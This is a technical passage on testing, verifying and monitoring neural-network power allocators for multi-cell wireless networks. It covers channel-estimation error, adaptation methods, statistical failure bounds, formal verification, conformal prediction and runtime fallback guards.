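The channel gains given to a network as input are estimates. If fading is independent across 100 antennas, averaging the received power of one pilot across them gives a user's average gain to within about 10%, or 0.4 dB. Averaging over ten well-separated pilots reduces the error to about 3%. Signals from other users who share the pilot add an error that more averaging does not remove, and correlated fading across the antennas makes the average less accurate.

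Channel estimation errors hurt the solver too, so a test should split the harm at each error level into input loss and network loss, treating the estimated channels as the false input.

Shen and colleagues prove a limited form of robustness to missing channels. In each layer of their graph network, a node receives a list of 32 numbers from every neighbour and keeps only the largest value in each position. At most 32 neighbours therefore determine the result, and losing any of the others does not change it. The theorem does not cover the loss of a link to one of these determining neighbours, which may well be the strongest interferer, or an error that makes a weak link appear strong. In their tests, the network received only the channels of links shorter than 500 m and reached 96.5% to 97.8% of what WMMSE achieved with all channels. They did not test noisy estimates.

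*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, describes theoretical results showing that graph networks are stable, meaning that a small change in the channel causes only a small change in the allocation. This limits the harm from estimation errors, but it can lower the sum rate, because the allocation that maximizes the sum rate can change abruptly. Suppose two links have signal and interference gains of about 1, noise of 0.1 and a maximum power of 1. Using only the slightly stronger link at full power gives 3.46 bit/s/Hz. If the other link becomes slightly stronger, the best allocation is to use only that one instead. A network that shifts gradually between these allocations passes through half power for both links, which gives only 1.75 bit/s/Hz. The max-product problem has no such jumps, because its convex form has one optimum that moves gradually with the channel.

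### Remedies compared by data and time

Wang and colleagues divide responses to uncertainty into robust ones, which use a fixed design that tolerates change, and adaptive ones, which adjust the design using new observations. The first three remedies in the table are robust and the other three are adaptive.

| Remedy | Data before use | New data after a change | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training data | Examples of every expected condition | None | None |
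| Graph or unfolded network | 10,000 channels for Shen and colleagues' power control | None | None |
| Adversarial training on regret | 100,000 channels of one type | None | None |
| Transfer learning | Any trained network | Thousands of channels | Shorter than continual learning |
| Continual learning | Any trained network | Thousands of channels, plus a stored sample of old ones | Minutes |
| Meta-learning | Channels from several conditions | A few | A few updates |

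Training on varied data is the simplest remedy when an engineer can list and simulate the expected conditions. A graph network needs less of this data. Shen and colleagues trained one on 10,000 channels and compared it with a fully connected network trained on ten million. With 50 links and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the graph network reached 102.5% of WMMSE's sum rate, while the fully connected network reached 67.0%. Adversarial training suits cases where data exists for only one condition.

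Transfer learning continues training the network on data from the new condition, which can overwrite what it learned from the old one. *Learning to Continuously Optimize Wireless Resource in a Dynamic Environment* (Sun, Pu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shopping mall, where a network that adapts to the crowd at a special event may serve the ordinary crowd badly the next day.

One remedy, continual learning, keeps a small memory of earlier channels and does not need a signal that conditions have changed. In a test with ten transmitter-receiver pairs, data arrived in batches of 5,000 channels, the memory held 2,000, and each update trained the network on both the new batch and the memory. The algorithm fills the memory with the channels on which the network does worst relative to the WMMSE solver.

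Sun, Pu and colleagues compared training methods on four types of channel, introduced one after another: Rayleigh, Rician, and two based on node positions in a small and a larger area. Continual learning performed nearly as well as retraining on all 80,000 channels seen so far, while transfer learning performed much worse when an unusual type arrived. In a related beamforming task with three user areas, continual learning took about 400 seconds on a 16-core computer to fit the data from all three, while full retraining took 1,100. Transfer learning finished sooner but never fitted all three.

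Those times don't include collecting channel data or computing labels. Chowdhury and colleagues measured 16 ms per WMMSE run for 20 pairs. At that rate, 5,000 labels take 80 seconds. Liu and Yang cite work in which channel statistics change within tens of seconds, which is too fast for this kind of update. Continual learning is better suited to changes that last for hours or longer, such as a seasonal shift in where people gather.

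Meta-learning aims to adapt from much less data. A common version chooses starting weights $\theta$ that perform well after one training step on a new condition:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_c\ell_c\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell_c(\theta)\big),$$

where $\ell_c$ is the training loss under condition $c$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. Ye and colleagues report that such methods have let receivers adapt to a changed channel from only a few pilots. That task is decoding signals, and its result may not carry over to power allocation. The starting weights are also chosen for what they become after the step. In one hybrid precoding study that Liu and Yang cite, a meta-trained network without adaptation reached only about half the performance it had after sufficient fine-tuning. An operator who uses meta-learning has to make sure that the adaptation step runs before the network takes over.

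*Fused Constrained Policy Reuse Optimization for Wireless Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a method that combines neural networks from related sites, expert rules and a new network, and learns how often to use each. Its convergence proof covers only the end of learning, so an operator still has to enforce the constraints before then. Ye and colleagues add that every adaptive method requires measurements, signalling and computation, and may overreact to a brief disturbance. An evaluation should count both against the gain.

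### Simulated, ray-traced and measured channels

None of the tests above used channels recorded over the air. Chien and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Chowdhury and colleagues drew theirs at random from statistical formulas, and Liu and Yang leave real-world datasets to future work. Sun, Pu and colleagues present some results under the heading "Real Measured Channel", but those channels come from DeepMIMO, a dataset made by ray tracing, which calculates the paths of radio waves through a computer model of streets and buildings. Unlike random draws, ray tracing captures the obstacles and reflections that users in the same street share, but it misses anything not included in the model, such as passing lorries or a faulty antenna.

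This leaves anyone assessing a product with incomplete evidence. Other groups may have tested learned allocators on measured channels, and a supplier with such results should be able to show them. An operator can also test the neural network without putting it in control, by recording channel gains at the site for some weeks and running both the network and the solver on the recording.

### A test plan for changed conditions

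The plan changes one condition at a time and keeps the others at their training values, so any loss in performance can be traced to that condition. The following ranges would be reasonable starting points for the running case.

| Condition | Value in training | Values to test |
|---|---|---|
| Path-loss exponent | 3.76 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of shadowing | 0 dB | 4 and 8 dB |
| Line-of-sight power relative to scattered power | No line of sight | 0, 10 and 20 dB |
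| Correlation between neighbouring antennas | As simulated | Up to 0.9 |
| Users per cell | 5 | 1 to 10 |
| User positions | Spread evenly | Clustered at one spot; all at the cell edge |
| Noise power | −94 dBm | −100 to −88 dBm |
| Age of the position reports | 0 s | 0.1 to 5 s, at several speeds |

At every point, the evaluator recalculates the averages $a$ and $b$ for the new condition and reruns the solver with them. Using the same random user layouts throughout makes small differences easier to detect. If the solver can stop at a local optimum, as WMMSE can, it should run from several starting points, because a poor solution from the solver makes the network look better than it is.

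Test results should include the network's objective value and lowest user rates, each as a share of the solver's, and how often and by how much its outputs violate the constraints before and after any correction.

Each sweep should continue until the network clearly fails, since losses can rise suddenly, as they did between correlations of 0.6 and 0.8. The last acceptable value becomes an operating limit that the operator can monitor in service. After varying each condition separately, the evaluator should test combinations that occur at the site, such as a dense crowd with a clear line of sight, because two changes that are tolerable separately may be harmful together.

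Some test conditions should stay out of both training and tuning. If an engineer chooses the adversarial step size by checking results at a correlation of 0.8, the score at 0.8 no longer measures how well the network handles a condition it was not prepared for.

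## Bounding the failures that tests did not sample

An allocator that passes every random test and attack may still fail on an untested layout. Statistics can put an upper bound on how often this happens, provided that future layouts resemble the tested ones. Formal verification can prove that no input in a given region, however rare, causes a failure.

### What a clean test run can show

Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of layouts. It passes $n$ independent random tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean run:

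$$p\le1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

The bound for 500 tests is 0.6%. An allocator that makes a decision every 10 ms makes 8.64 million a day, so a failure rate of 0.6% would mean about 52,000 failures a day. They would probably come in clusters, because a user at 30 m/s moves only 30 cm between decisions, and a layout that causes one failure changes little before the next decision. The failures would total almost nine minutes a day, which could be one long outage or thousands of short ones.

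Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes about 26 million tests without a failure. That many tests is practical for budget violations, since each test needs only a pass through the network and a sum. Comparing user rates with the solver's is slower because the solver must run on every layout. If the solver takes one second per layout, 26 million layouts take 300 days on one processor.

Tests with a few failures still give an upper bound on the failure rate, but a higher one. Five failures in 500 tests give an observed rate of 1% and an upper bound of 2.1%.

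The formula requires independent tests. In the running case, 500 layouts and four cells give 2,000 outputs, but the four outputs for a layout may not be independent. All four networks receive the same 40 coordinates, so an unusual layout can make several of them fail together. If they always failed together, the 2,000 outputs would contain no more information than 500 tests. A run without failures provides no data on how often failures coincide, so an evaluator should count layouts instead of outputs, and count a layout as failed if any of its cells fails. This gives a bound of 0.6%, compared with 0.15% if all 2,000 outputs were counted as tests. The 0.6% bound also holds for the average failure rate per cell, which cannot exceed the failure rate per layout.

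Choosing among networks weakens the bound too. If an engineer tests 20 trained copies on the same 500 layouts and keeps one that passed, that copy may have passed by luck. Dividing the 5% by 20 corrects for this and doubles the bound to 1.2%.

### Bounds for every input in a region

Wang and colleagues call a system robust if, among other things, its cost stays below a chosen limit for every value in an uncertainty set. A verifier tries to prove that a trained network meets this condition. It takes the network's weights, a region of inputs (such as all positions within 20 cm of the reported ones), and a property that the output must have. It gives an upper bound on the worst-case harm in that region, while a gradient attack gives a lower bound because it finds harm that can occur.

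For a single linear layer, the upper bound takes one line. If $y=\sum_iw_ix_i+b$ and no coordinate changes by more than $\epsilon$, then

$$|\Delta y|\le\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|.$$

For the FGSM example with gradient entries of 20, −15 and 5 mW per metre and shifts of 0.2 m, the bound is 8 mW. FGSM reached exactly this change, so the bound is exact for a linear layer. If the total power at the true positions never exceeds 492 mW, no such shift can push it above 500 mW. Keeping this 8 mW margin weakens the signal by only 0.07 dB.

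An output layer that enforces the budget by construction makes the margin unnecessary, but it leaves the split of power between users unprotected. A verifier can check the split as well. User $k$ keeps at least a share $s$ of its cell's power if

$$\hat\rho_k-s\sum_i\hat\rho_i\ge0.$$

The left side is a weighted sum of the outputs, so it can be built into the network's last layer. Rescaling doesn't change the shares, so the result also holds for the corrected allocation as long as the outputs are positive.

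The verifier should combine the outputs before it bounds them. Suppose one output has weights of 30 and −10 mW per metre on two coordinates, and another has −25 and 15. Their sum has weights of 5 and 5, so shifting each coordinate by up to 0.2 m changes it by at most 2 mW. Bounding each output separately and adding the bounds gives 16 mW, because that calculation lets the same coordinate move in opposite directions at once.

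*GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models* (2023) checks many properties together by converting a set of possible violations into extra ReLU layers, so that a verifier finds the worst violation in a single run. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The method comes from work on electrical grids, but it would suit a cell with five users and five minimum shares.

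### From one layer to a whole network

Interval bound propagation repeats the linear calculation layer by layer. The upper bound of each unit combines positive weights with the upper ends of the incoming intervals and negative weights with the lower ends (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*). If the activation function never decreases, applying it to the ends of a unit's interval gives the ends of the interval for its output. The calculation is fast, but it ignores how units depend on each other.

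For example, let one coordinate shift by $x$, between −0.2 and 0.2 m. Two hidden units compute $\mathrm{ELU}(5x)$ and $\mathrm{ELU}(-5x)$, and the output is 10 mW times their sum. Each unit lies between −0.63 and 1, so interval bounds put the output between −12.6 and 20 mW. The true range is 0 to 3.7 mW, because the two units cannot reach their maximum at the same time. This excess width builds up over the layers, so the bounds for a deep network are often too wide to use.

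Linear relaxation tracks the dependence by enclosing each activation between two straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 1, $\mathrm{ELU}(z)$ lies above $z$ and below $0.82z+0.18$. When the verifier adds the lines for $z=5x$ and $z=-5x$, the terms in $x$ cancel and leave a range of 0 to 3.7 mW. This range is exact, but linear relaxation usually gives a range wider than the true one. The verifier α-CROWN narrows it by using gradient descent to adjust the slopes of the lower lines.

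Both methods are incomplete. If their bound satisfies the property, the property holds. If it does not, the answer is "unknown", since the network may be safe and the bound merely loose. Complete methods return either a proof or a real counterexample, given enough time:

- A mixed-integer program represents each ReLU unit by a binary variable, on or off, and a solver searches the combinations.
- A satisfiability solver (SMT, for satisfiability modulo theories) splits the problem into the same cases by logical reasoning.
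- Branch and bound divides the input region or the on-off cases into parts, and applies fast incomplete bounds to each part.

### What ELU means for tools built for ReLU

M1 and M2 use ELU, which is curved for negative inputs. Interval bounds work without change because ELU never decreases. Linear relaxation needs new lines, which are easy to find because ELU is convex. The chord between the ends of the interval lies above the function, and any tangent lies below it. For inputs from −1 to 1, the chord is at most 0.20 above ELU, compared with 0.50 for ReLU, so ELU need not make the bounds looser.

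ELU prevents an exact mixed-integer encoding, because no finite number of straight pieces reproduces a curve. The exact formulation in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Quantum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is likewise limited to piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU. A builder can still get a valid proof by approximating ELU with short straight pieces and adding the largest approximation error to the bound, but any counterexample then has to be checked on the real network. ELU also allows fewer units to be simplified, because a ReLU unit is exactly linear whenever its input keeps the same sign throughout the region, while an ELU unit is exactly linear only if its input stays positive.

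Retraining with ReLU avoids these problems but may reduce accuracy. Le and colleagues worked with a network that reconstructs images from radio signals and uses PReLU, an activation with a trainable slope for negative inputs. Replacing PReLU with ReLU reduced image quality by 1.78 to 2.22 dB, so they extended the verifier instead. A proof for a retrained network does not apply to the original, so an operator who retrains with ReLU has to deploy the retrained version.

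### Exactness against network size

M1 has 165 hidden units, which with ReLU would allow up to about $5\times10^{49}$ on-off combinations. M2 has 1,029 units, so its limit would be far higher. In a small region, the practical number is much smaller because most units keep the same sign throughout. Checking the region within 20 cm of one layout should therefore be far easier than checking every layout in a 250 m cell.

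Work on electrical grids shows that exact worst cases quickly become hard to compute as the grid grows. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks* (2026) searches for the largest distance by which a network's output misses the feasible set. It reaches a proven worst case for grids with 3 and 14 buses (connection points). For 37 buses, the worst case found and the proven bound still differ by 55% at best. The bound is still valid, and it may be enough if the operator can leave a generous margin.

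Incomplete methods scale to larger networks, and training can make a network easier for them to certify. One simple bound on a network's sensitivity is the product of the largest amplification in each layer. ELU and ReLU never amplify a change, so the bound depends only on the weight matrices. Le and colleagues penalized this product when training their largest decoder, which has 143,400 parameters, and it fell from 215.6 to 25.5. The certified bound on the average pixel error fell from above 1, which is useless for pixels between 0 and 1, to 0.08. Larger penalties destroyed image quality.

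Describing the disturbance accurately also helped. In Le and colleagues' radio model, an error in the channel estimate rotates all transmitted symbols by the same unknown angle. A verifier that gives each symbol its own interval must also cover cases in which the symbols rotate by different angles. The researchers instead made the shared rotation an input to the network, represented by two numbers. For the largest decoder, the median certified error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. With angles of up to 10°, the verifier certified 192 cases instead of 19.

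The same technique would work for M1 if a faulty reference signal moved all 20 reported positions by the same distance in the same direction. The verifier would then search over 2 numbers instead of 40.

Le and colleagues also sent images between two small radios. The largest error they observed was 0.082, against a certified limit of 0.128. The certificate covers noise within three standard deviations on each axis. They point out that this range contains 99.7% of the noise on any one axis, but not 99.7% of the noise on all axes jointly. If the noise is independent across the decoder's 512 axes, it stays within the range on every axis only about 25% of the time. The same calculation for random errors in 40 coordinates gives 90%, or 99.7% if the range is extended to four standard deviations.

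### Verified networks in wireless systems

Researchers have applied verification to several radio tasks. *Certified Robustness of Antenna Selecting Neural Networks for Massive MIMO Wireless Communications* (Kim, Lim and Choi, 2025) studies a network that chooses which antennas to switch on. *A Method to Verify Neural Network Decoders Against Adversarial Attacks* (Shen and Li) uses interval analysis to bound the harm that an attacker with limited power can do to a channel decoder. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed-integer formulation for networks that transmit only the features a task requires.

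Le and colleagues mention that they verified a power-control network in earlier work. Anyone who wants to do the same for M1 or M2 should compare the network's activation function, number of inputs and size of the certified region with those in the earlier work, because each can determine whether a verifier finishes.

### Properties over whole ranges of inputs

A proof around one layout covers only that layout's surroundings. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, instead checked properties over whole operating ranges. One of their subjects is CMARS, a network trained by reinforcement learning to assign blocks of radio resources to slices. A slice is a part of the mobile network that serves users with similar requirements. They tested three properties:

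- More demand from other slices must not raise this slice's allocation.
- A worse channel must not lower the slice's allocation.
- A small change in any of the inputs must not change the allocation much.

The diffRL tool runs two copies of the network side by side. One receives an arbitrary input from the operating range, and the other receives the same input with a small change. For every pair of allocations that would break the property, diffRL uses a verifier to check whether some input makes the first copy output one allocation and the second copy output the other. The property holds if no such input exists for any pair.

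CMARS has 19 inputs, two or three hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, and 15 or 30 possible allocations. Its four versions therefore have 2,191 to 3,742 parameters, at most about half as many as M1. Checking each of the first two properties took 28 queries for 15 allocations and 105 for 30, and the third property took twice as many. Zangooei and colleagues limited each query to 600 seconds, so running 105 queries one after another takes at most 17.5 hours.

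They compared Marabou, an SMT verifier, with the mixed-integer solver Gurobi and with alpha-beta-CROWN, which uses branch and bound. Gurobi settled every query for the versions with two hidden layers but ran out of time on some queries for those with three. Among the three-layer versions, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi in the one with 15 allocations, and alpha-beta-CROWN finished every query for the one with 30 allocations.

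The verifiers proved most queries safe for the versions with 30 allocations, but they also found violations. In one lightly loaded situation, changing the inputs by no more than 0.1% of their range raised the allocation from 3 blocks to 29. In another case, a small change reduced it from 9 blocks to 1. Random tests could easily miss such inputs.

The proofs are weaker than the properties suggest. The number of queries implies that a change counted as a violation only if it was at least 8 of 15 blocks, or 16 of 30. The property would still hold even if a slice lost 7 of 15 blocks because its channel got slightly worse. A smaller tolerance would require more queries.

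Input ranges matter as much as tolerances. Zangooei and colleagues also studied Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. They replaced its hyperbolic tangent activation function, which many verifiers cannot handle, with ReLU. When each of Aurora's nine inputs was restricted to 70% of its range, all three verifiers proved all three properties. Over the full ranges, Gurobi found a violation of every property and the other two verifiers ran out of time. The restricted region contains only $0.7^9$, or about 4%, of the full volume. With 40 inputs, the same restriction would leave less than a millionth of the volume.

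A third system, Pensieve, chooses the quality of streamed video. A version with 27,142 parameters gave about 45% fewer unknown results than one with 103,174 and earned nearly the same reward. For an allocator, this is another reason to prefer the smallest network that meets the rate target.

The right properties depend on the objective. A slice with a promised service level needs more resources when its channel worsens, but an allocator that maximises the sum rate may correctly give a weak user less power or none. An evaluator should therefore run the solver on the same pair of inputs before treating a violation as a fault. Zangooei and colleagues note that satisfying the properties is not enough, because a network that always returns the same allocation satisfies all three.

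### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction puts an error margin on the output of any model, using recorded examples instead of the model's weights. A base station could use it when choosing a user's data rate, which depends on a predicted SINR. The transmission fails if the real SINR is too low.

Suppose the operator records 19 layouts after training and finds that the prediction was never more than 2.4 dB too high. If the next layout comes from the same conditions, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest error, so the probability that the next error exceeds 2.4 dB is at most 1/20, or 5%. This holds for any network and any distribution of errors. With $n$ records and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the margin is the error at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ when the errors are sorted in ascending order. For 199 records and an allowed failure rate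 of 5%, the margin is the 190th error.

Conformal risk control extends this to losses other than a simple hit or miss. Let the loss be the share of a cell's five users whose transmission fails, and let $\lambda$ be the margin subtracted from every predicted SINR. A larger margin never causes more failures. The operator chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

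where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average loss on the $n$ records. The second term allows for the worst possible loss, 1, on the next layout. Suppose 199 records with five users each give these results:

| Margin | Failed transmissions out of 995 | Left side of the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dB | 90 | 9.5% |
| 2 dB | 48 | 5.3% |
| 3 dB | 42 | 4.7% |

For a limit of 5%, the operator has to choose the 3 dB margin, because the 2 dB margin does not meet the condition even though only 4.8% of the recorded transmissions failed.

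Both guarantees are averages over layouts and over the sets of records an operator might collect. With only 19 records, there is about a one in seven chance that later errors will exceed the margin more than 10% of the time. With more records, the failure rate varies less from one set to another. An average failure rate of 5% also allows a rate of 25% in crowded cells, if cells are crowded a fifth of the time and never fail otherwise. An operator who needs a failure rate of at most 5% in crowded cells has to calibrate on those cells separately.

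The guarantee also depends on future layouts resembling the recorded ones. If a new building changes conditions for 10% of layouts and 40% of transmissions fail in those layouts, an overall failure rate of 5% rises to 8.5%. The guarantee does not hold against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because the records contain no such inputs. A milder problem is that recordings made 10 ms apart are nearly identical, so a thousand of them may represent only a few distinct situations.

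An online version drops the assumption that conditions stay the same. Osvaldo Simeone and co-authors used it to schedule urgent wireless traffic, where a base station has to reserve resources before it knows how many packets will arrive. Applied to the SINR margin, the basic rule is

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after a failure and 0 after a success. With $\eta=1$ dB and $\alpha=5\%$, every failure raises the margin by 0.95 dB and every success lowers it by 0.05 dB, so one failure balances 19 successes. If a margin of 20 dB always prevents failure, the margin can never exceed 20.95 dB. Starting from zero, at most 5.21% of 10,000 decisions can then fail, however conditions change. The rule needs to learn the result of every decision, and it limits only the long-run average, so the failures may all fall in the busiest hour.

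### What each bound covers

| Method | What the result covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Average failure rate under the tested conditions | Rare failures, attacks, new conditions |
| Gradient attack | Harm that can certainly occur | Worse inputs that the search missed |
| Formal verification | Every input in the region | Inputs outside the region; cases that end as "unknown" |
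| Conformal prediction and risk control | Average failure rate if conditions stay the same | Individual layouts, attacks, new conditions |
| Online conformal methods | Long-run average under any conditions | When the failures occur |

Probability can also set the size of the region. *Robust Resource Management for SAGIN using DNN-Driven Channel Uncertainty Learning* (2026) studies networks that combine satellites, aircraft and ground stations. It uses a neural network to learn a set that contains the true channel with a chosen probability, and the allocation has to work for every channel in that set. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% enlarges the set. The design used less power than one built for the worst case. A design that ignored channel errors used even less power but did not meet its service requirements.

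An evaluator of M1 could combine verification with sampling. For each of 500 random layouts, the verifier checks whether every user keeps an acceptable share of power under all shifts of up to 20 cm. If it proves this for all 500, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 99.4% of layouts from the same distribution withstand every such shift, including the worst one an attacker could find. If the verifier returns "unknown" for 30 layouts, the evaluator counts them as failures, and the 99.4% drops to about 92%.

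## Checking outputs and falling back during operation

Pre-deployment tests and proofs cover only the conditions that people thought to include. After deployment, an operator can add a guard, software that checks each allocation before the base stations use it and replaces bad ones with allocations from a simple rule.

### A guard around the network

The fallback rule has to take little computation and always be available. Equal power suits the running example, where each of the cell's five users gets 100 mW. It needs no inputs, stays within the power budget and leaves no user without power.

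Equal power is also hard to beat on the max-product objective. If interference depended only on each cell's total power, dividing that power equally would be best, because the product of five numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. A learned allocator can improve on equal power only by lowering a cell's total power or by exploiting differences in how much interference each user's signal causes. Before training a network, an operator should use the solver to measure how large that improvement can be.

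The guard works as follows.

1. Check the inputs. Reject positions that are missing, out of date or physically impossible, those that fail a radio cross-check, and layouts outside the tested range. After a rejection, send equal power.
2. Run the network.
3. Enforce the constraints by raising very small outputs to a minimum and rescaling.
4. Estimate the objective for the network's allocation and for equal power, using the same gains.
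5. Send the allocation with the higher estimate, or equal power if the deadline arrives first.
6. Log the inputs, the choice and the gap between the two estimates.

For the max-product objective, a convenient measure of the gap is the average difference in estimated SINR, in decibels:

$$D=\frac1{20}\sum_{j,k}10\log_{10}\frac{\hat\gamma_{jk}(\mathbf p_{\text{net}})}{\hat\gamma_{jk}(\mathbf p_{\text{eq}})}.$$

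A gap of 1.5 dB means that the network's product of 20 SINRs is 1,000 times that of equal power.

The comparison has to cover all four cells together. If each base station chose separately, the four choices could combine into an allocation that nobody had evaluated. With two options per cell, there are only 16 combinations, so a central guard can evaluate all of them.

### What the guard guarantees

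The result is never worse than equal power allocation on the estimated objective, no matter how badly the network fails or whether the cause is altered inputs, unfamiliar conditions or corrupted weights.

The true objective can still be lower, because the gains are estimates. The gain of each user's wanted signal, $a_{jk}$, cancels in $D$, so only errors in the interference gains matter. If each interference gain is within 0.4 dB of its true value and the noise power is correct, $D$ is wrong by at most 0.8 dB. A guard that uses the network whenever $D$ is positive could therefore lose up to 0.8 dB per user, on average, compared with equal power. Requiring $D$ to be at least 0.8 dB removes this risk but also rejects some allocations that are slightly better than equal power.

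A guard that receives the same false inputs as the network can accept a harmful allocation. Suppose false positions make one user appear to interfere with each of three others at a gain of 0.5, when the true gain is 0.01. The noise power is 0.1, and other interference is negligible. Cutting that user's power from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the estimated product of SINRs by 6.4, so the guard accepts the cut. With the true gains, the cut reduces the product to 13% of its original value. A guard that used gains measured by the base stations would reject the cut, so an attacker would have to falsify those measurements too.

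The guarantee also covers only the overall objective, not each user. If one user's SINR falls by 10 dB while the other 19 gain 0.6 dB each, $D$ is still slightly positive. The guard can prevent this with a second condition, for example that no user's SINR falls more than 3 dB below its value under equal power.

### What the check costs in the running case

Checking 20 users requires a 20-by-20 matrix of interference gains. Given these gains, calculating all the SINRs for both allocations takes about 900 multiplications and divisions, less than a seventh of the operations in one pass through M1.

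Obtaining the gains takes far more computation, which is why M1 and M2 use positions instead. Building the M-MMSE precoders by direct matrix factorisation takes around a million complex multiplications per channel realisation across the four base stations. Averaging over 100 realisations would take as much arithmetic as tens of thousands of passes through M1.

An operator can avoid much of this work. The base stations already estimate channels and build precoders to send data, so they can average the gains over successive transmissions. With MR precoding and Rayleigh fading, closed-form formulas give the gains directly from the 80 large-scale fading coefficients. Because the averages change slowly, the guard can reuse the same gains for several decisions. Calculating the gains from reported positions and the path-loss formula takes the least work, but then neither the guard nor the network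 would account for a newly parked lorry.

Once measured gains are available, a solver could use them too, so the network saves only computation time. Chien and colleagues timed both methods on a desktop computer for four cells with five users each. Their iterative algorithm took 30.90 ms to choose the data powers, while their neural network, PowerNet, took 2.99 ms without a graphics processor. These times are only a rough guide to the running example because they are for uplink power and a sum-rate objective. Saving about 28 ms is essential if a decision is due every 10 ms, but much less important if one is due every 100 ms.

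For a sum-rate objective, WMMSE may need little enough computation to serve as the rule. *Towards Optimal Power Control via Ensembling Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that its networks generally need more floating-point operations than WMMSE. The networks can still be faster because many of their operations run in parallel, while each WMMSE round has to wait for the one before. The network for ten transmitter-receiver pairs has layers of 100, 200, 100 and 10 units and needs about 41,000 multiplications. That is enough arithmetic for more than 100 rounds of single-antenna WMMSE.

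### Starting the solver from the network's answer

A solver can also use the network's allocation as its starting point. The max-product problem is convex in the logarithms of the powers, so a solver that runs to completion reaches the same optimum from any starting point. A bad starting point, even one that an attacker caused, can therefore only delay the answer. To limit that delay, the solver needs a time limit, and the guard needs to fall back to equal power if the solver reaches it.

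The time saved by starting a solver from the network's powers depends on the algorithm. Interior-point methods, a common choice for geometric programs, approach the optimum from well inside the constraints, and a start close to the boundary can slow them down. Since the max-product optimum lies on the boundary, a builder can scale the network's powers down slightly first or choose an algorithm that isn't slowed by such a start.

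WMMSE can end at different stationary points depending on where it starts. No round lowers its objective, so if it starts from the network's allocation, its result is at least as good on the channel gains it receives, even if a deadline stops it after two rounds. But it cannot restore power to a user whom the network has switched off, because if $v_k$ is zero, the next $u_k$ and $v_k$ are also zero. Raising zero outputs to a small positive power before the first round avoids this. Alizadeh and Tabassum's Frank-Wolfe search also starts from a network's output.

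### Auditing a sample of decisions

To measure how far the network's allocations are from the optimum, the operator has to run the full solver on some of the logged decisions, because comparison with equal power can't show this. These audits can run after the base stations have applied the allocation, so they don't delay it. At 31 ms per run, auditing one decision in 100 adds about 0.3 ms of processing per decision on average, plus the work of obtaining the channel gains.

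A sample that small misses many brief faults. If the allocator decides every 10 ms, a one-second fault affects 100 decisions, and a 1% random sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of them. For a three-second fault, the chance is 95%. The operator can also audit every decision where $D$ was close to zero or negative. Those results should stay separate from the random sample, because including them would make the average regret look larger than it is.

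To separate input loss from network loss in a position-based network, each audit should run the solver on gains calculated from the reported positions and again on measured gains. A large input loss means the positions are false or no longer describe the radio conditions.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

Monitoring only for drops in performance can miss a change in operating conditions. In *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN*, Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues (2025) simulated moving a network that compresses channel reports from small urban cells to large ones. Its accuracy could rise after the move because channels in large cells are simpler. Switching to a network trained on large cells still improved accuracy by about 10%, but a monitor that checks only for drops would not have triggered the switch. They therefore recommend also comparing the inputs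 with the training data.

For M1 and M2, statistics on user positions would reveal a crowd gathering in one corner of a cell but not a new building. To detect the building, the monitor can track the difference between measured gains and those the path-loss formula predicts. A lasting difference for users in one area suggests a new obstacle there.

Another warning sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of copies of a network trained from different random starting weights. The copies tend to give similar answers on layouts like those in the training data and to diverge on unfamiliar ones. Running five copies of M1 takes about 34,000 multiplications, a sixth of the number needed for one pass through M2. But all five receive only positions, so a new building does not change how much they disagree, and they can still be wrong when they agree.

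Phones also report signal quality, which the base station can compare with the SINR it predicted. This feedback arrives after the decision, and the network may not be the cause of a poor result. For example, Huang and colleagues note that a drop in signal-to-noise ratio lowers accuracy even when the network still suits its environment. The logged gap $D$ helps to distinguish worse channels from a worse network because it compares two allocations on the same channels. If user rates fall but $D$ stays the same, the channels have probably become worse. If $D$ also falls, an audit can show whether the solver's advantage over equal power has shrunk too. If it has, the network may still be as good as before.

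All this monitoring uses radio resources. Huang and colleagues point out that taking more measurements makes a neural network easier to track but reduces the savings that justified using it.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

A low threshold catches changes sooner but raises more false alarms. Suppose the monitor calculates one statistic per minute. The statistic follows a normal distribution while conditions are unchanged, and a lasting change raises its mean by three standard deviations. If its values are independent from minute to minute, the rates are as follows.

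| Threshold | False alarms | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1.9 a day | 2 minutes |
| 4 standard deviations | One in 22 days | 6 minutes |
| 5 standard deviations | One in 6.6 years | 44 minutes |

Smaller changes take longer to detect, and a shift of one standard deviation takes 44 minutes to cross the lowest threshold. A cumulative sum detects it sooner. Each minute, this method subtracts half a standard deviation from the current value and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. If the alarm is set at a total of five standard deviations, the method detects the same shift in about 10 minutes on average and raises a false alarm roughly every 15 hours, compared with every 12 hours for the simple threshold.

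Real measurements from successive minutes are not independent, so these figures are only a starting point. An operator can measure the false-alarm rate by replaying several weeks of normal recordings, and the detection rate by adding artificial changes to them.

### Falling back in time

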